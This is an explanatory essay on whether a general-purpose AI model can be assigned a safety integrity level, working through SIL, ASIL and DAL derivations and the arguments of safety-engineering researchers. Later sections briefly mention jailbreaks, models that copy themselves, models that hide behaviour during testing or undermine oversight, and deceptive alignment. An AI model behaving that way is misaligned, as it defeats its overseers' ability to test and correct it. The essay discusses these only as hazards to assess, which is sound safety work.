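# Assigning integrity levels to a general-purpose AI model with no defined operational context

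## How integrity levels are derived, and which inputs a general-purpose model lacks

An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function or component, or how reliable it must be, according to the harm its failure could cause. Industrial control has four Safety Integrity Levels (SIL 1 to 4), the car industry has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL A to D), and civil aviation has five Development Assurance Levels (DAL E to A, with A the strictest). Because a higher grade requires more analysis, testing and independent review, and so costs more, engineers derive the grade from a hazard analysis. This study identifies the situations in which a system could cause harm and judges how severe and how likely the harm is.

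Deriving an integrity level starts from the operational context: the system a component sits in, the environment it works in and the function it is meant to perform. General-purpose AI models have no defined context when they are released. One company releases a model that can draft letters, write software and operate other programs, and other companies then build it into products that the developer may never see. People disagree about whether such a model can have an integrity level at all, and how to set it, because it lacks a few specific inputs that the usual derivation needs.

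### Risk, and two ways to fail

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), takes its vocabulary from the international guide on safety terms. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. For example, a vessel of hot gas under pressure is a hazard, and its risk depends on how often it might burst and how badly the burst would harm people nearby.

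To find hazards, analysts often apply a list of guidewords (none, too much, too early, opposite, other than) to each of a system's outputs and work out what would follow from each deviation. The guidewords describe departures from an intended function, so the method works only where somebody has written down what the output ought to be. For example, analysts can consider "too much" coolant because a designer specified the flow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that AI may require new guidewords such as "is a lie" or "is biased". They also point out that this analysis relies on assumptions about the environment, and that stating those assumptions correctly is often the most error-prone part of the engineering effort.

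Integrity levels have to deal with two kinds of equipment failure. One is random hardware failure, which *Failures and Failure Classification* (Lundteigen and Rausand), following IEC 61508, defines as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. For example, relay contacts corrode and sensors drift. Engineers can predict the rate of these failures by counting them over thousands of relays, and can fit a second relay in case the first one sticks.

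Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes a systematic failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Failures caused by software faults are systematic. If a programmer types the wrong pressure limit, every copy of the program has the wrong limit, and a second computer running the same code will fail at the same moment as the first.

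That is why an integrity level for software is mostly a level of rigor. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC 61508, 2010) accepts that nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures. It therefore lets developers claim a level's numerical target if they meet all of that level's requirements for specification, design, testing and assessment.

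Testing alone cannot show that a system fails rarely enough for the most demanding uses. Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that a system that has run for a given time without failure has about an even chance of running that long again without failure. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours by observation, a team would have to watch the system for around 115,000 years, or watch a thousand copies for more than a century. So engineers examine how the software was developed, and infer from the care taken that few faults remain.

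Trained models don't fit neatly into the division between random and systematic failures. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many of them are statistical models, which will sometimes be wrong even when their developers have followed every procedure. They would allocate part of the allowable rate of random dangerous failures to the model. This departs from IEC 61508, which treats software faults as systematic and advises against AI-based fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

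### Industrial control: an overpressure trip

IEC wrote IEC 61508 as a parent standard from which committees in particular industries make their own. The parent standard supplies a method, and the committees set the integrity levels, which IEC says "must be based on detailed information and knowledge of the sector application".

In a chemical plant, a control loop keeps the pressure in a vessel within range, and a separate trip closes the feed valve if the pressure passes a set limit. Brown (2000) uses a trip of this kind to explain the arithmetic in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, written at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The figures here are illustrative.

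The analyst begins by defining the equipment under control, which is the vessel, the process inside it and the control loop. At this point the analyst leaves out the trip and any other safety device. This step requires a specific system to draw a boundary around.

The next step is to estimate the unprotected frequency, the rate at which the accident would happen with no trip fitted. Analysts usually get it from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose the control loop lets the pressure run away once in ten years, and an operator always works beside the vessel. That makes 0.1 fatal bursts a year. Unless a control loop itself meets the IEC standard, nobody may claim that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, about once in eleven years. This step again depends on the system, and also on the environment,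 because a burst kills only if someone is nearby.

The analyst then sets the tolerable frequency. IEC 61508 contains no figure for it. In its part on choosing levels, IEC 61508 describes tolerable risk as the risk that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and lists the factors to consider: the severity of injury, how many people face the danger and for how long, the law, regulators' guidance, and talks with the parties involved. Members of the public normally get a stricter target than employees do, and accidents that could kill many people at once may need a separate criterion. For a burst that would kill one operator, this example assumes a target of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 50,000 years. This step needs the environment, meaning who is exposed and what they and their regulator will accept.

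The rest is division. The probability that the trip fails when the vessel needs it (the probability of failure on demand, or PFD) may be at most

PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ unprotected frequency = (2 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The inverse of the same ratio is the required risk reduction, here a factor of 5,000. The trip may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which is in the SIL 3 band of IEC 61508.

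| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

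The right-hand column is for functions that the plant needs more than once a year or continuously. If a loop must keep a temperature down at every moment, the hazard arises as soon as the loop fails, not when an occasional demand occurs. Brown explains that risk reduction is then not a very useful concept, and that the analyst compares the tolerable frequency directly with the rate of dangerous failures. A tolerable frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, so a continuous function with no other safeguard would need SIL 4. The table stops at SIL 4 because IEC accepts no claim below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system.

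The required level can change while the trip's electronics and code stay the same. Adding an independent mechanical relief valve that fails once in a hundred demands means the trip has to reduce the risk by only a factor of 50, which is SIL 1. Moving the vessel to a yard where staff are present one hour in ten, without adding the valve, lowers the unprotected frequency to 0.01 a year, the required factor to 500 and the level to SIL 2.

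Pipeline risers are a real example of this. According to HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers*, the risk of a leak may be relatively low where the highest pressure that threatens the riser is less than about one and a half times the rated pressure and within the pressure of the original water test. The performance required of a shut-off system therefore depends partly on the strength of the pipe it protects. A SIL is therefore a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one, as stated in the IEC explanatory text reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*.

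### Cars: braking without cause

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and replaces the division of frequencies with three ratings. The analysis cannot begin without an item definition. An item is a system, or a combination of systems, that carries out a function at the level of the whole vehicle. One example is automatic emergency braking, which watches the road ahead and applies the brakes when the driver has not. The item definition requires both a system and an intended function, and it states the item's purpose, its boundaries, the other parts it exchanges signals with and its operating conditions.

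The analysts then pair each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could occur. Unnecessary braking, for example, may cause a bumped head in a car park but can kill on a motorway with a lorry close behind. They rate each pair for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries the victim may well not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is the share of operating time a vehicle spends in the situation, with E2 meaning under 1 percent, E3 1 to 10 percent and E4 more than 10 percent. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is an estimate of whether the driver or the other people at risk could act in time. C1 means at least 99 percent of them could, C2 at least 90 percent and C3 fewer than 90 percent. Analysts must know the operating environment to assign all three ratings, including local traffic and the habits of ordinary drivers.

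| Severity and controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1, C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2, C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2, C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3, C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3, C3 | A | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management, which means the carmaker's ordinary processes are enough and no ASIL applies. A pair rated S0, E0 or C0 also gets no ASIL.

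Full braking at motorway speed would plausibly rate S3 (a high-speed rear collision can kill), E4 (cars spend much of their time on such roads) and C3 (the driver behind has no time to react). That combination is ASIL D. The bottom row of the table shows how the level changes with exposure alone. It falls to C if the fault could arise only in a situation that fills a few percent of driving time, to B if that share is under one percent, and to A if most drivers meet the situation less than once a year, although the fault is equally deadly in every case. A designer can also improve controllability, for instance by capping the braking force so that more of the drivers behind can cope. Moving from C3 to C2 lowers the level from D to C.

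The exposure rating describes the situation rather than the fault, so the table does not account for how often the braking software fails. ISO 26262 also excludes the number of vehicles carrying the item from the rating, so a function gets the same ASIL in a car that sells a thousand copies as in one that sells ten million.

The level applies to a safety goal, here that the car must not brake hard unnecessarily, and the hardware and software that implement the goal inherit that level. ASIL D requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that would violate the goal, and the strictest design and testing methods. As in IEC 61508, the software must follow the required methods but has no failure-rate target.

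### Aircraft: losing the brakes on landing

Civil aviation uses two guidelines from SAE International, an engineering society. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods. The process starts with a list of what the aircraft must do, such as control its flight path, navigate and slow down on the ground. For each function, analysts carry out a functional hazard assessment, recording the ways it could fail and how each failure would affect the aircraft, crew and passengers. This requires knowing the intended function, which is defined before anyone decides what equipment will perform it.

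ARP4761 uses wheel brakes as a worked example. If the brakes fail without warning on landing, the aircraft may leave the end of the runway at high speed. If the crew know beforehand, they can divert to a longer runway, alert the fire service and prepare the passengers. The same failure at walking pace near the gate might cause a collision with a parked vehicle. The guidelines call each combination of a failure and its circumstances a failure condition, and analysts put each one into one of five severity categories. To do this, they need to know the operating environment, including the phase of flight and what the pilots would know and could do.

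| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | Below 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin; heavier crew workload, possible injuries | Below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin | Below 10⁻³ | D |
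| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The landing without warning would be catastrophic, the landing with warning would be hazardous, and the slow collision would be major. The most severe classification sets the level, so the function gets DAL A. Regulators' guidance gives the probability targets, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the strictest target comes from the total flying hours of all aircraft of a type.

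Exposure does not lower a DAL as it lowers an ASIL. Landing takes a few minutes of a long flight, but a catastrophic failure during landing still means level A. A system's architecture can lower the DAL of its individual parts. If an accident requires two independent parts to fail together, ARP4754 lets developers build both to level B instead of one to level A. Developers need the system, or at least its design, to apply that rule.

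DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for level B, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E. At level A, testers must show that each condition within each decision in the code can independently change the decision's outcome, while at level C they need only execute every statement.

### The specimen model

An invented example with illustrative figures shows the gap. The example model is a text model that can also use tools to run searches, execute code and send commands to other software. Each week, one billion people hold ten conversations each with it, for a total of ten billion. Its provider, the organisation that develops the model and makes it available, runs a chat app and also sells access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. A company that builds the model into its own product is an integrator.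 The terms of use exclude medical uses and the control of safety equipment.

The derivation of a SIL does not depend on the technology inside the system. Braband and Schäbe treat any control system as a black box when they determine its SIL, because the level follows from what happens when the system gives a wrong output. An AI system can be treated the same way. The difficulty is that the level depends on the system's surroundings. Braband and Schäbe give no level for speech recognition, and write that it depends on what is done with the result and on whether there are safe backups. Three uses of the specimen model put it in three different surroundings.

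A lay person asks the chat app how much painkiller to give a feverish child. The severity is clear because an overdose can kill, but almost everything else is in doubt. The provider may not know the child's weight, what other medicines the child has taken, or whether the parent will check the answer against the leaflet in the packet. Where a plant relies on a person as a layer of protection, HSE typically assumes that an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. No comparable figure exists for a worried parent checking a dose. The terms of use also exclude the question, so on paper the provider never intended the model to perform this function.

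The second user is an engineer who has the model write code for a plant's emergency shutdown. The plant already has a derived integrity level for that function, and the engineer can look it up. If the code is for the trip on the chemical vessel, the level is SIL 3, or SIL 1 with the relief valve in place. Because the model is not part of the running system, IEC 61508 would treat it as a support tool, in the same class as compilers, whose output can end up in the executable code. The provider sees a request for a few dozen lines of logic, and may have no way to tell a real plant from a student exercise.

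The third is a carmaker that builds the model into a voice assistant for operating vehicle functions. As the integrator, it can write an item definition. The result depends on which functions it connects. Changing the radio station would be QM. Moving the driver's seat at motorway speed or changing the cruise control's set speed would need a proper rating, and the carmaker has the driving data to make one. It is open to interpretation whether cruise control counts as control of safety equipment, which would put it outside the provider's terms.

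The provider has only part of one input. It knows how much traffic the model carries, but not what share of it would be dangerous to answer wrongly, and none of the three derivations can use a raw count of conversations. The choice between low and high demand in IEC 61508 also depends on whose demands the analyst counts. Demand is low if the analyst counts one parent who asks about a dose once in two years, but continuous if the analyst counts all the parents who ask the model such questions.

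| Input | Derivation that needs it | Specimen model at release | Drug dose in the chat app | Shutdown code | Car assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | All three | Blank | Blank; a person acts on the text | Vessel, control loop and trip | The vehicle and the functions connected |
| Intended function | All three | Blank beyond "produce text and use tools" | Blank; the terms exclude it | In the trip's specification, though the terms exclude it | In the item definition |
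| Environment | All three | Blank | Blank; patient and household unknown | Site layout and staffing | Roads, traffic and drivers |
| Severity | All three | Blank; from no harm to many deaths | Up to the death of the patient | Deaths at the plant | From none to fatal, by function |
| How often the dangerous situation arises | IEC 61508, ISO 26262 | Partly filled: ten billion conversations a week, dangerous share unknown | Blank | From the plant's fault tree | From driving data |
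| Chance that someone averts the harm | ISO 26262; often IEC 61508 | Blank | Blank | Code review and testing at the plant | Driver's ability to override |
| Other layers of protection | IEC 61508, ARP4754 | The provider's own filters only | Packet leaflet or pharmacist, if consulted | Relief valve, if fitted | Limits that the carmaker builds in |
| Tolerable frequency | IEC 61508; fixed by category in aviation | Blank | Blank | Set by the operator and its regulator | Not a separate step in ISO 26262 |

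## The view that only a system in use can have an integrity level

Most of the inputs for the specimen model are blank at release, and one response is to leave them blank. On this view, an integrity level belongs to a function of a particular system. The plant's trip and the carmaker's assistant can each have one, but the model has none at release, however well the provider built it. Most people who argue this way work in safety engineering and are applying IEC's existing rule for SILs to AI.

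### Why a general model resists assessment

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, makes the fullest engineering argument for this view. Most audits of AI test a model's general properties without defining an operational envelope, the range of conditions in which the system must work properly. Without an envelope, Khlaaf argues, assessing a general model is "intractable due to the sheer number of applications and therefore, risks posed". She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness rules and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She thinks it is unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

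Khlaaf also objects to how AI developers use the word "safety". They often call a model safe when it follows human intentions and values, a property they call alignment. To a safety engineer, this shows only that the system meets its requirements, and a system can do harm while meeting them. In her example, one requirement for a self-driving car is to take the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Writing that rule requires knowing that the software drives a car on a road among other drivers.

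The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They attribute several common practices to the assumption that safety is a property of models, including companies' spending on red teaming (attacking their own models before release to find weaknesses) and policymakers' search for a threshold of training compute above which to intervene. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), they argue that current safety efforts are limited because this assumption is false. The comparison with a computer also applies to accidents, since an analyst who knew everything about a desktop computer still could not tell how serious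 its failure would be without knowing what it was used for.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make most sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people deploy it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Khlaaf could accept this, because it is a claim about where to apply safety measures. A provider that trains its model to give more accurate drug doses has improved the model but still has no severity or demand rate from which to derive an integrity level.

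### An operating envelope for AI

Khlaaf proposes adapting the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving, where developers use it to describe the conditions for which they designed a system. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm, and its developers should record that difference in the ODD. Her version for AI has five categories, which the table fills in for her example of a skin cancer classifier and for the parent's question to the specimen model.

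| Category | What assessors record | Skin cancer classifier | Drug dose in the chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, from 17 such as health, law and transport | Human health | Human health |
| Users and agents | Who uses the system, whom it affects, who labels data or supervises | End user | Parent as user, child as the person affected |
| Vector | Where the harm enters: data, model, software or interface | Training data | Chat interface |
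| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability and others | Race | Age |
| Assets | Data, equipment, money, staff | Data | None obvious |

Assessors choose an application and a part of the system, go through every category and subcategory, and record the hazards that come from their interaction. For the classifier, the hazard is training data that under-represents some groups of patients, which makes the classifier more likely to miss a cancer on non-white skin. The assessors then grade each hazard's severity on a four-level scale, adapted from a 2022 hazard analysis of code-writing models that Khlaaf co-wrote, and its frequency on a five-level scale. The two grades together make a risk index. Measures that lower the index become safety requirements, and the assessors repeat the scoring until no undesirable risk remains. A general model that companies will deploy in many fields needs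 a separate assessment for each intended use.

The index ranks the risk that a system poses, including how often the AI goes wrong, while an integrity level sets how rigorous the developers must be. Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An ODD therefore supplies the context that the specimen lacks, but does not show how often the dangerous situation occurs.

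Her argument depends partly on the number of applications, so the assessment would become tractable if someone could cut the list to a manageable length. A group at the University of York argues from the nature of harm itself, so shortening the list would do less to answer their argument.

### One robot in two buildings

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the traditional assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. They use "upstream" safety for work on frontier models that examines capabilities apart from any application, such as whether a model could explain how to make a bomb or evade human control.

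Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it applies and focus on the integrity of the control software. In a factory the people in danger are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before work starts and switch it on again from a safe distance. The robot is the same in both places, but the control software needs the higher integrity level in the care home and the isolating switch needs it in the factory. Someone examining only the robot could not tell which part needs the higher level.

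McDermid and colleagues apply the same reasoning to test results. In traditional safety work, the target for unsafe failures may be one in a million operations or fewer, while in evaluations of frontier models, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) succeed tens of percent of the time. Those rates look far from acceptable, but McDermid and colleagues add that acceptability depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

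The York group has also described an alternative, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). It uses a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top module contains the argument that the use is ethically acceptable, weighing safety against values such as privacy and fairness. Below it is a module for each system, and below that are one or more modules for the AI models inside the system. A general-purpose model can have its own module, covering its capabilities and safeguards, but that module serves only to support a claim about a system.

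One of their examples shows how the context changes the work on the model. The team had a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and reward, that recommended treatment for sepsis. Clinical knowledge identified a hazard that no general test of accuracy would have revealed, which is that a sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can cause serious harm. The model recommended such a change in 35 percent of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients had made one in 3 percent. The team added a penalty for large changes to the training objective, altered the inputs and retrained the model, which reduced the figure to 8 percent. Knowing that the model would be used on a hospital ward let the engineers interpret the 35 percent figure and trace a requirement from the hazard into the training code.

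### The assistant and the shutdown code

The view is easy to apply to the in-car assistant because the carmaker has a vehicle to analyse. In the item definition, the assistant takes spoken requests, passes them to the specimen model and lets the model send commands to the radio, the driver's seat and the cruise control. The analysts apply guidewords to these commands to identify malfunctions, such as a command nobody requested, a seat that moves too far or a speed other than the one the driver named. They rate each malfunction in the situations where it could occur. All the ratings here are illustrative.

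| Malfunction and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio changes station on any road | S0 | E4 | C0 | QM |
| Cruise control speeds up in a town | S3 | E3 | C1 | ASIL A |
| Seat slides back at motorway speed | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |

The cruise control gets a low grade because drivers use it in towns for only a few percent of their driving time and nearly all of them would brake at once. The seat gets a higher grade because the exposure is higher and more drivers would fail to cope, although a driver who can't reach the pedals may still steer.

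The carmaker can lower the integrity level required of the model without changing the model, for example by adding a separate controller that ignores seat commands while the wheels are turning. ISO 26262 allows developers to divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, and one permitted division of ASIL C assigns ASIL C to one element and QM to the other. The seat controller would then carry ASIL C, and the model's part could fall to QM. One model in one car could therefore have three different integrity requirements, and adding a simple controller could remove one of them.

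McDermid and colleagues propose that the provider's upstream testing should still supply classes of deviation, general ways in which a model goes wrong, which engineers can translate into their own settings. For example, a model may perform worse when its surroundings differ from its training data. Engineers working on a self-driving car would then ask whether different road signs in France and Germany could lead it onto an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues call this idea speculative and leave the method to future research.

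The plant's trip already has a level, SIL 3 without the relief valve, but that level doesn't apply to the model that writes the shutdown code, because the model is not part of the running system. The model can still leave a fault in the code that has no effect until the pressure rises, possibly years later.

IEC 61508 addresses this in its rules for offline support tools, which it sorts into three classes instead of assigning them SILs. Class T1 covers tools whose output cannot reach the running code, such as text editors. T2 covers tools that test or check the software, where a defect could hide an error but not create one. T3 covers tools whose output can reach the running code, including compilers and the specimen.

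Developers who use a T3 tool need documents that define its behaviour, an assessment of how it could fail and how far they rely on it, and evidence that it behaves as documented, either from validation tests or from a record of successful use on similar work. They must also qualify each new version. A compiler's maker can meet these conditions because a programming language has a definition to test the compiler against, but no document defines the right answer to a request for trip logic. The same prompt may also produce different code on different days, and the provider may replace the model behind the API whenever it chooses.

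If developers lack such evidence, IEC 61508 requires other effective measures against faults the tool could introduce. For the specimen, the engineer should in practice treat the model's code as if an unknown colleague had written it, and put it through the full review and testing that SIL 3 requires. This is demanding, but the plant's staff know what to do and who must do it.

In the car industry and in aviation, a tool's grade depends even more explicitly on how people use it. ISO 26262 has three tool confidence levels. A team gives a tool the strictest, TCL3, if its errors could affect the vehicle and later steps would probably miss them. If later steps would almost certainly catch the errors, the tool gets TCL1, which requires no qualification. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a code-generating tool only if they rely on it to replace checks they would otherwise carry out, and how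 strictly they must qualify it then depends on the level of the software it helps to write. Two teams could receive identical code from the model and correctly grade the model differently. This strongly supports the view, since both standards deal with general tools of uncertain reliability and tie a tool's grade to its job.

### A question with no integrator

When a parent asks a chat app about a painkiller for a feverish child, no carmaker or plant operator comes between the model and the dose, so no one writes an item definition or draws a fault tree. McDermid and colleagues describe three ways in which AI reaches its users: developers adapt a general model to a specific purpose, they build a narrow model from scratch, or people use the general model "directly" for whatever tasks they choose. There is an obvious party to apply the downstream method in the first two cases, but not in the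 third, which includes the parent's.

This exception is substantial. If one conversation in 100,000 concerned a child's medicine, an illustrative figure, the specimen would answer 100,000 such questions every week. Khlaaf's categories cover the question adequately, as her table of headings shows, and a death falls into her highest severity grade. But she calls for an assessment of each intended use, and the provider's terms exclude medical uses. This exclusion removes the reason to assess the use without changing the parent's behaviour.

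Holders of the view can answer that the chat app is itself a system in use and the provider is its integrator. The provider wrote the interface, chose the filters and can see the traffic, so it should either analyse drug questions or design the app to exclude them. I find no weakness in the first half of this answer, and the answer moves the duty to the party best able to fulfil it.

The second half is harder because a filter that blocks dose questions is a protective function, like the trip on the vessel, and the provider can't say how reliable it must be without estimating how often parents ask and what a wrong dose would do. Either way, the provider has to analyse a use it did not intend, which goes further than Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per intended use, and it has to do so for every serious direct use. McDermid and colleagues concede that engineers do most safety analysis by hand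 and that manual analysis is intractable at the scale of general-purpose AI, so they call for automated tools.

Another answer, from McDermid and colleagues, is to divide the work among regulators. A maritime agency can judge AI that plans a ship's voyage, but has neither the legal power nor the capacity to look beyond shipping. New national AI regulators could handle direct uses of a general model, such as attempts to sway an election, and advise the specialist agencies on the rest. A regulator would then oversee the parent's question, but someone would still have to do the analysis. In the downstream tradition, developers do most of the analysis and independent reviewers examine it, so the regulator would have to order the provider to do the work, which again treats the provider as an integrator.

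A stricter holder of the view could say that the drug question has no level, and that nobody should rely on a function without one. This is a reasonable position for a chemical plant, where the operator can refuse to install a trip that has no level. Nobody screens the app for the parent in this way, and it answers the question whether or not anyone has assigned a level.

### Harm before and across applications

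Some dangers can arise before a model has an application. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which McDermid and colleagues discuss, sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk without further safeguards. One concerns a model that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. Such a model could cause harm from its developer's own data centre, before any carmaker had written an item definition for a system using it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues more broadly that many proposed AI policies do not address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

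Habli and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that even these capabilities need surroundings to do harm. They write that a model able to help an amateur make a known biological weapon could not cause the harm alone, because it would still require an amateur with hostile intentions and access to materials. This is correct, but it is equally true of the trip's software, which can't hurt anyone without a vessel. It follows that an analyst must include society in the system, but not that the analyst must wait for a particular product.

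They also concede that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during testing or undermining oversight, are "concerning regardless of the specific context". They would not call such behaviour safe or unsafe, but they say developers should ensure with high confidence that models don't exhibit it, and assess the safety risk once they know the deployment context. But demanding high confidence because of the harm a failure could do is close to assigning an integrity level, and here the demand applies to the model before anyone has chosen a use.

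Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, offer a better way to keep the view consistent. They criticise AI researchers' safety cases for frontier models, which are mostly made at the point of deployment and based on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash, and that a proper safety case runs from the start of development to the system's retirement. On that reading, the developer's laboratory is also an operational context, with its own staff, computers and network connections, and engineers can look for hazards there before release.

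Their worked example extends beyond the laboratory, though. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events: the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it only appears to share its developers' goals. The argument also includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The example includes no specific product, user or place. The three authors define a safety case by its application and environment, but here they analyse hazards at the level of the model.

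Feakins and colleagues also see a possible counterpart to SILs in the companies' capability levels, and suggest industry standards for the hazards behind them. However, a company sets a capability level by deciding which abilities call for safeguards, not by working out a required risk reduction. The usual calculation would also fail for the worst outcomes because, as they note, the severity would appear infinite if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They turn instead to the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, under which a developer may stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

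Failures that many systems share are a separate difficulty. Aviation engineers use the term "particular risks" for events that affect many parts of an aircraft, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. McDermid and colleagues extend the term to general-purpose AI, and imagine the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at the same time. Something similar could happen in chemical plants if engineers at fifty sites asked the specimen for trip logic and it made the same subtle mistake for all of them. Each site's analysis would miss the pattern because it covers only that site's vessel. Even within one plant, an analyst might count a trip and its backup as independent when the model wrote the code for both. That plant can correct its fault tree by recording where the code came from. Only the provider or a regulator with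 a view of the whole industry can see the pattern across fifty sites, which is why McDermid and colleagues would assign such risks to the national AI regulators.

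## The view that a model can hold a level on stated assumptions

A carmaker that builds a general-purpose model into its voice assistant also buys microcontrollers, sensors and an operating system, often from suppliers who don't know which car will contain them. Many of these parts still carry an integrity level, because the standards let a supplier assign one for an assumed use, as long as the supplier writes the assumptions down and the buyer checks that they hold. On this view, the provider of a general-purpose model could do the same. It would make assumptions about how the model will be used, publish them, and claim a level that applies only where they are true.

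### Parts graded before anyone knows their use

ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German association of electrical and electronic manufacturers, explains how this works for software. The supplier has no vehicle from which to derive safety requirements, so it assumes some and assigns an ASIL to them. It then verifies and analyzes the software with the rigor that this ASIL requires, and builds a safety case for the assumed requirements. It also delivers a safety manual that lists those requirements and the assumptions of use, which are the conditions the buyer must meet for the claimed level to hold. For example, a chip maker might assume that the buyer will fit an external timer to reset the chip when its program hangs.

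The integrator then derives safety requirements from its own vehicle, compares them with the assumed ones and checks every assumption of use. Where something doesn't match, ZVEI has the integrator either add other safety measures or treat the part as unsuitable. Texas Instruments sells a component on these terms, without naming a vehicle, to help systems reach ASIL B. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, which covers the terms in a chip's safety documents, makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all the assumptions. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook this work. As early as 2012, *Safety Element out of Context*, a paper for SAE International, described the difficulty of applying the arrangement across a supply chain that runs from carmaker to semiconductor supplier.

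IEC 61508 has a similar arrangement under other names. The standard calls a part a compliant item if its supplier claims it conforms. The part cannot have a SIL of its own, because a SIL belongs to a whole safety function, but it can have a systematic capability, graded SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses confidence that the part's protection against systematic faults is good enough for the matching SIL, if the buyer follows the safety manual. A pressure sensor with SC 3 may therefore be used in the vessel's SIL 3 trip, but the trip reaches SIL 3 only if the valve, the logic and the testing are also good enough.

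The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group, explains that the manufacturer knows how a part fails, but only the integrator knows the rest of the safety function, the process it protects and the facilities for testing it. Nobody can therefore call a failure mode safe or dangerous without knowing the application. For example, a valve that sticks closed is safe on a vessel's feed line but dangerous on a cooling line. The association also points out that IEC 61508 requires a safety manual but not a certificate, so a part sold with a certificate and no manual does not comply.

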